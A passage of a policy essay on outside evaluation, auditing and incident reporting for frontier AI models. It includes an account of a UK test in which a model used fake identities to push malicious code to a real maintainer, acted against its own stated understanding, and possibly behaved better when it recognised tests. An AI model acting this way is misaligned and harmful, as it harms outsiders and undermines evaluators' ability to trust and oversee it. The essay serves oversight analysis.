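The Code also requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Access can include, for example, a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safeguards. None of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison reported giving evaluators access to internal activity in 2025. Signatories may not store or analyze the evaluators' tests without permission.

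California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment, including how much they relied on third-party evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. SB 53 does not require third-party testing, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it used no third-party evaluators.

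Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets the usual deadline at 72 hours. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

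None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. California and New York will learn how a company assessed its own model, while the AI Office should also receive some findings from people outside the company. None of the laws includes graded audits or licensed verifiers, which would go further.

### A British test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI models try to break into them. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

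On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff soon found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and a week later published its *Incident Report*, which found no evidence of resulting harm.

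AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself and caught the behavior through general network monitoring, up to three days after it began. The institute conceded that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved, and that in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by the intended route. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

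California's law probably would not have required Anthropic to report the incident. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer, but Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger and failed. The federal crash order similarly does not cover driverless cars that illegally pass school buses.

### Two accounts of the same test

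AISI ran the test and held the transcripts, so Anthropic depended on the institute for the record, whereas California had depended on Cruise for the record of its crash. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could study complete transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted ones. Both published their analyses on October 23.

AISI and Anthropic agree on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI had counted ten runs, but one of them involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to both accounts, internet access was deliberate and the filters were off.

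Mythos 5 showed this behavior in nine of 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. The nine runs are not independent evidence, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The rate at which Mythos 5 would start such behavior on its own may therefore be lower than 21%.

Anthropic's public explanation changed over time. Its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasized the need to discuss how to evaluate such agents safely. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three of the company's own to a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow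 task. In October, the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Because AISI had the transcripts, Anthropic could hardly have given a much milder account. But on July 30 it had disclosed three incidents of its own without that constraint. The company later searched its transcripts for more cases, reported four in all, and said it had found no others of similar severity. Nobody outside the company can confirm this without the same transcripts.

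Anthropic had also described both faults in earlier system cards, so governments could have read about them before July. But these general warnings evidently did not prepare AISI for what the model would do with an open internet connection.

### Did the model know that the target was real?

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps, so they added to that summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test.

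After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters for licensing because asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than letting it work on a long task. A regulator that relied on the answers would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits. Five of the six other models compared in this experiment had a similar gap.

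The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or less.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Better training may be the reason, or the models may have recognized the test. AISI considers the evidence insufficient to tell. In its scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this far more often.

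If recognition explains the improvement, a low rate in a government's test is weak evidence of how the model will behave with customers. Testers can reduce the problem by making simulations more realistic, but using the real internet instead is dangerous, as AISI found in July. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, but the developer usually holds them.

AISI also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models, so it had only indirect evidence that training had rewarded finishing the task too strongly. Anthropic has that information, but it has an interest in concluding that its newer training works. METR, which has no stake in the test or the model, is receiving the transcripts and is due to review the incident independently. METR would probably need Anthropic's training records too to settle the disagreement about the newer models.

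## Proposals for independent evidence on frontier AI

AISI could not tell why Anthropic's newer models behaved better in AISI's tests, partly because Anthropic held the training records. Several proposals from 2026 would give outside evaluators a standard way to see such records, and bills in Congress would require the largest developers to open them. The proposals and bills differ in who picks the evaluator and what happens after a bad finding.

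### Four levels of audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check company accounts. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They would give each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
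|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies, mostly about one system | Best current practice, recommended for every frontier developer |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | Not yet feasible |

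The labels would make it harder to present a light check as a thorough one. A regulator reading an AAL-1 report would know that the company could have misled the auditor. California's DMV was in a similar position when it watched the video Cruise played.

The developer would normally hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that companies can't choose a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report. A bad finding would have no legal force of its own, so its effect would depend on whether insurers, investors and government buyers refused to deal with a company that failed the audit.

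Each audit finding would also specify the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when those conditions changed. Few of the licenses for cars and medical software work this way. California's mileage count, for example, continues through software updates.

Several contributors to the paper work for METR or Apollo Research, which already evaluate models and would gain influence if audits became common. This is a reason to read their case for auditing with some care, though they are also among the few people with experience evaluating these models.

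### How much an evaluator can see

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means for a particular model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels, which they match to three phrases in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
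|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values | Substantial | A large jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

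The access levels describe what the evaluator can examine. They are easy to confuse with the assurance levels, which describe how far a reader can trust the conclusion.

Deeper access can reveal rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. If an evaluator with black-box access asks 100 times, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. The evaluator can use these to calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the evaluator can write down in advance.

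The length of access also matters because a short period leaves evaluators no time to fix a faulty test and run it again. Their access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. It also leaves a problem with AL1, because someone has to decide which updates are minor. California dropped a rule on updating safety cases because of the same problem.

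### Security of the model

Developers mainly object that deeper access could help someone steal the model. A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards. Even log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work is over. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, uses a matrix to rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending ordinary requests to examining training data and computing equipment. It then assigns each protective measure to the developer,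 the evaluator or both, so that neither can assume the other has dealt with it.

Many of the remedies are ordinary. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, review rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let evaluators use grey-box tools without holding the weights. Banks and drug companies already let inspectors see confidential information under similar rules. The objection is therefore strong against handing over a copy of a model, but much weaker against letting evaluators work inside the company, as METR has done at Anthropic.

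The RUSI ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from records of actual leaks, and Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators, not regulators, and only closed models, whose weights are not public. It appeared two months before AISI's test of Mythos 5 reached real people. None of the seven risks obviously covers a model that leaves a test on its own initiative, so the matrix needs a row for that risk.

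### What the industry wants from outside checks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, sees outside checks as a supplement to developers' own tests. As Hurel and colleagues summarize its position, evaluators can confirm that a developer's tests are sound, test the same safety claims with their own methods, and add skills or staff that the developer lacks.

The developer knows its model best, and an evaluator with three weeks cannot repeat months of internal testing. But confirming that the developer's tests are sound does not reveal what it chose not to test. Industry-sponsored drug trials did as well as others on most standard quality checks and still favored the sponsor. Independent methods are more valuable because their results can contradict the developer's, provided the evaluator can publish them. Extra staff may add no independence if the developer directs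 their work.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed legal proposal is a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two outside checks:

- A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own published safety framework.
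- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The second check matters more because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Each verifier would propose its own measures and methods, and the under secretary would have to find them adequate, so the developer would not choose the test.

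A model meets the bill's standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The bill gives no method for weighing benefits against this risk, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets the standard.

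The process would run as follows:

1. The developer gives the verifier unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The verifier describes any important limits on its access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.
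4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can challenge the redactions and read the full version.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model.

Sending the report to both sides at once improves on current practice, since the developer cannot soften the findings before officials see them. But the bill does not itself require the developer to make the verifier's recommended changes. A developer could receive a critical report, answer it on time and carry on, as long as the danger was not imminent. Upstart similarly declined its monitor's main recommendation on fairer models. The under secretary could write rules requiring corrective action, so the gap may be fixable without a new law.

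The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors the bill because it draws on specialists' expertise and keeps technical standards out of the statute. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive also supports it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft.

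Trahan has since revised the bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). As of December 4, Obernolte had not formally sponsored the new version, though he and Trahan were still talking. The new version keeps the independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have displaced parts of those laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

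Two new proposals compete with the revised bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so developers may have auditors before Congress decides what those auditors can see or publish.

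### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous models, Quartz (2026) reported. The company then drafted a bill based on these proposals and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how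 blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

| | Private audits | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Developer, on standard terms | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer, from registered evaluators |
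| Who pays | Developer, unless someone finds a better arrangement | Presumably the developer | Developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| What the evaluator may see | Non-public records, systems and staff, depending on the level | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The developer's models and safety practices |
| Who learns the result | Board in full, public in summary | Commerce and the developer together, then the public with redactions | Commerce within 72 hours, if the risk is imminent |
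| After a bad finding | Insurers, investors and buyers decide how to react | Commerce can suspend the model if the risk is imminent | Commerce can ask a court to block the model |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after a weekend of criticism, Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It had made that promise by October 19. When Hashim and colleagues counted the serious frontier bills on December 4, they did not include Anthropic's.

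### Evaluators who need the developer's money

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete under Anthropic's draft to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, thinks competition will improve verification methods as long as the government holds verifiers accountable for results.

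The July FRONTIER Act gives Fathom's argument some support. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and recommended a fix. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could go years without an embarrassing failure. A power to order a second assessment to check the first is the better safeguard. If Commerce ordered these checks at random, a verifier could not tell which of its assessments another firm would repeat.

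Perhaps fewer than ten companies would count as very large developers. A verifier with three clients would lose about a third of its income by offending one of them. The bill forbids large developers to tie the annual auditor's fee to the result, but the auditor would still fear losing next year's contract. The simplest remedy would be for Commerce to collect fees from all the developers and assign the verifiers itself. The bill already requires large developers to pay fees for a public register, which is a partial precedent.

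Relying on a company for access creates the same dependence as being paid by it. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it could not have done the work without the company's cooperation. A legal right of access, as in the FRONTIER Act, is the best solution.

### Scarce experts and slow results

Developers employ many of the people who could judge a frontier model, and few independent groups have the necessary skills. AISI assessed 30 models in the two years to 2025, or just over one a month. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for the whole. A general auditing firm could then bring in outside biologists, for example, but this would not increase the number available. The White House's December deadline could worsen the shortage by sending every developer to the same few groups at once.

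Delay is a more serious problem. The July bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable license is issued, a very large developer has a year to hire a verifier, whose first report may take another six months. The first report could therefore arrive two years after the bill became law, plus however long licensing takes. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too slow. Congress could make the access rights take effect first, since METR and others could use them immediately.

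Once the system was running, the FRONTIER Act would cause little delay, because developers could release models between reports. But a new model could then be in wide use for months before the verifier reported on it. The MONITOR Act would prevent this by requiring approval before release, but that would delay useful models while evaluators worked.

### A government that misuses the power to block

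The June restrictions made this objection hard to dismiss. Anthropic had lost its two most advanced models for 19 days, with no published evidence against them. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote in a reply to critics that a power to halt models "should be guarded against abuse," and that the draft bill sent the decision to a court for this reason. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces that reply and argues that a dangerous model has to be taken down first, because some harms cannot be undone. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

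The July FRONTIER Act would let the secretary take a model down before a hearing, but with limits. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the secretary cannot repeat it on the same facts. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a written finding. The bill would also be the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, though they might still use them by citing a different reason.

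These limits would have helped less in June than it might seem. The government could have imposed a 19-day ban entirely under a provisional order, which the courts generally could not have reviewed until a final order followed. The secretary would have had to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have had to publish it. When lifting the ban, the secretary would have had to publish the reasons for doing so, but not necessarily the reasons for imposing it.

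Allowing a judge to halt a model within a day on an evaluator's report, with a full hearing soon afterwards, could meet both sides' concerns. Cimino compared Anthropic's proposal to the emergency powers in workplace safety law, and Mowshowitz points out that judges can already act under that law without warning the employer.

### A minimum number of runs

California requires 50,000 test miles, and Utah reviews 250 prescriptions before it relaxes supervision. The equivalent for a general-purpose model would be a minimum amount of supervised use before wide release.

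A popular model handles millions of conversations, so a large sample would be easy to collect, but a conversation about a recipe provides no evidence about how the model would respond to someone trying to build a weapon. Even a million conversations without a serious failure would be compatible with a rate of three failures per million, by the rule of three. At that rate, a service handling a billion conversations a week would have 3,000 serious failures in that time. The calculation also assumes that future users will resemble past ones, whereas a malicious user searches for a request that works.

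A minimum number of runs makes more sense for one kind of task at a time, such as long jobs on a computer network. AISI ran Mythos 5 on its network challenge 43 times. Even if no run had shown misconduct, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%. A rule requiring 3,000 runs could lower that upper bound to 0.1%, but long runs are expensive and an update might make the results obsolete.

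### Incident reports with a clear trigger

The federal crash order works fairly well because a physical impact is easy to recognize. The July FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident," which means unauthorized access to the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or certain deceptions of the developer. The Mythos 5 incident would qualify only if it counted as a loss of control, which the bill does not define. Companies could disagree about what that term covers, as they did about disengagements in California.

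A better trigger for reporting would be an event that can be recorded in a computer log, whether or not anyone was hurt. Regulators could require developers to report each time a model entered an outside system without permission, created an account under a false name, or sent code to a stranger. Some reports would be trivial, like the reports of scraped bumpers under the crash order, but officials could see a pattern before a disaster.

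The bill's deadline starts when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may never learn of them, a weakness the NTSB found in Ford's reporting. The bill also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. But the under secretary is required to review only the developers' reports, so a maintainer whom a model had deceived might get no answer.

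### Usage figures and logs

Incident counts should be accompanied by a measure of how much the model was used, so that readers can calculate a rate. This could be the hours the model spent working as an agent, or the number of actions it took on outside systems, with separate figures for customers and the developer's own staff. Developers of closed models already have most of these numbers, because they control or rent the computers that run the models. The July bill does not list such figures among the contents of a developer's public report on a model. Adding them would take little work, although developers would probably ask to keep some confidential.

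Crash rates per mile can be compared with those of human drivers, but general-purpose AI use has no similar baseline. Nobody knows how often a human contractor with the same network access would break into a stranger's system, and the rate would differ for every job. The practical alternative is to compare each model with its predecessor on the same kinds of work. As with the CFPB's figures on Upstart, this would not reveal a fault that both models shared. Even the developer lacks usage figures for open models, which anyone can download and run.

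Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time of the events. The Act's July text requires developers and verifiers to keep the material behind each assessment for five years, but it does not specify what a model's activity log should contain. California's rules for test cars at least specify sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

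### Records the developer does not keep

Austin's school bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations without the company's help. Outside organizations also hold records of what frontier models do. Software repositories keep all the code submitted to them, and banks and cloud providers keep their own logs. AISI itself detected the Mythos 5 incident through ordinary network monitoring. Regulators could ask these outside organizations to search their records, as cities could ask their bus operators.

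However, a model acting through an ordinary-looking account is harder to recognize than a Waymo car on video. A repository's operators might find malicious code without knowing that an AI wrote it, let alone which one. Lawmakers could require AI agents to identify themselves, as cars do with license plates. This would help with well-behaved agents and careless companies, but not with a criminal who removes the label or a model that invents false identities, as Mythos 5 did.

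Some risks leave no trace outside the company that built the model until it is too late to prevent harm. If a model explains to someone how to make a pathogen, only the developer's logs will record it. The logs are also the only record of what models do when developers use them solely for their own research, which is the strongest argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

### A paid monitor

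Upstart presumably paid its monitor, but the monitor chose the tests and published the results. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have a similar role. Unlike Upstart's monitor, they would also have the advantages of a license they could lose and a regulator that reads their reports.

Upstart's monitor had an easier job than a verifier of frontier models would have. It studied one kind of decision, and everyone could calculate the ratio of approval rates even when they disagreed about what to do next. Upstart still updated its software before the monitor had finished one analysis. A verifier of frontier models would face more frequent changes and a vaguer question, because no ratio shows whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could make its findings more useful by reporting narrower facts, such as whether an attacker can get around a safeguard within 40 hours of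 work.

Upstart also appointed its monitor under an agreement with two of its critics, which gave them a say in the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose among licensed verifiers.

### Tests fixed in advance

In the IDx-DR trial, the researchers set the pass marks in advance and a contractor locked the software. A developer and its evaluator could likewise agree beforehand on the number of runs, the tools the model gets and the result that would delay a release. This would prevent the most common argument after a bad result, over whether the test was fair. It would also have helped in June, when the government apparently had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model.

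A fixed test covers only the dangers that someone thought of. IDx-DR performed one task, but a general-purpose model may acquire an ability that no one planned to measure. Evaluators therefore need some time to explore freely, and should report those findings separately from the results of the agreed tests.

Developers can also train a model on questions they know in advance. Publishing the method and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret, as proposed for driving tests, would work here too. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own criteria and protect them against gaming.

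No eye scanner behaves better because it suspects that it is in a trial, but some AI models may. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in ordinary use it misbehaves at rate p. The test will then show a rate of

(1 − r) × p.

If the model recognizes 90% of its tests and misbehaves in 1% of them, its rate in ordinary use could be 10%. An evaluator can estimate the share of tests a model recognizes by counting how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but it may recognize a test without mentioning it. White-box access might help, if evaluators can find signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Evaluators could also replay real tasks from the developer's logs, which should be harder to tell apart from ordinary work than invented scenarios. They can get those logs only from the developer.
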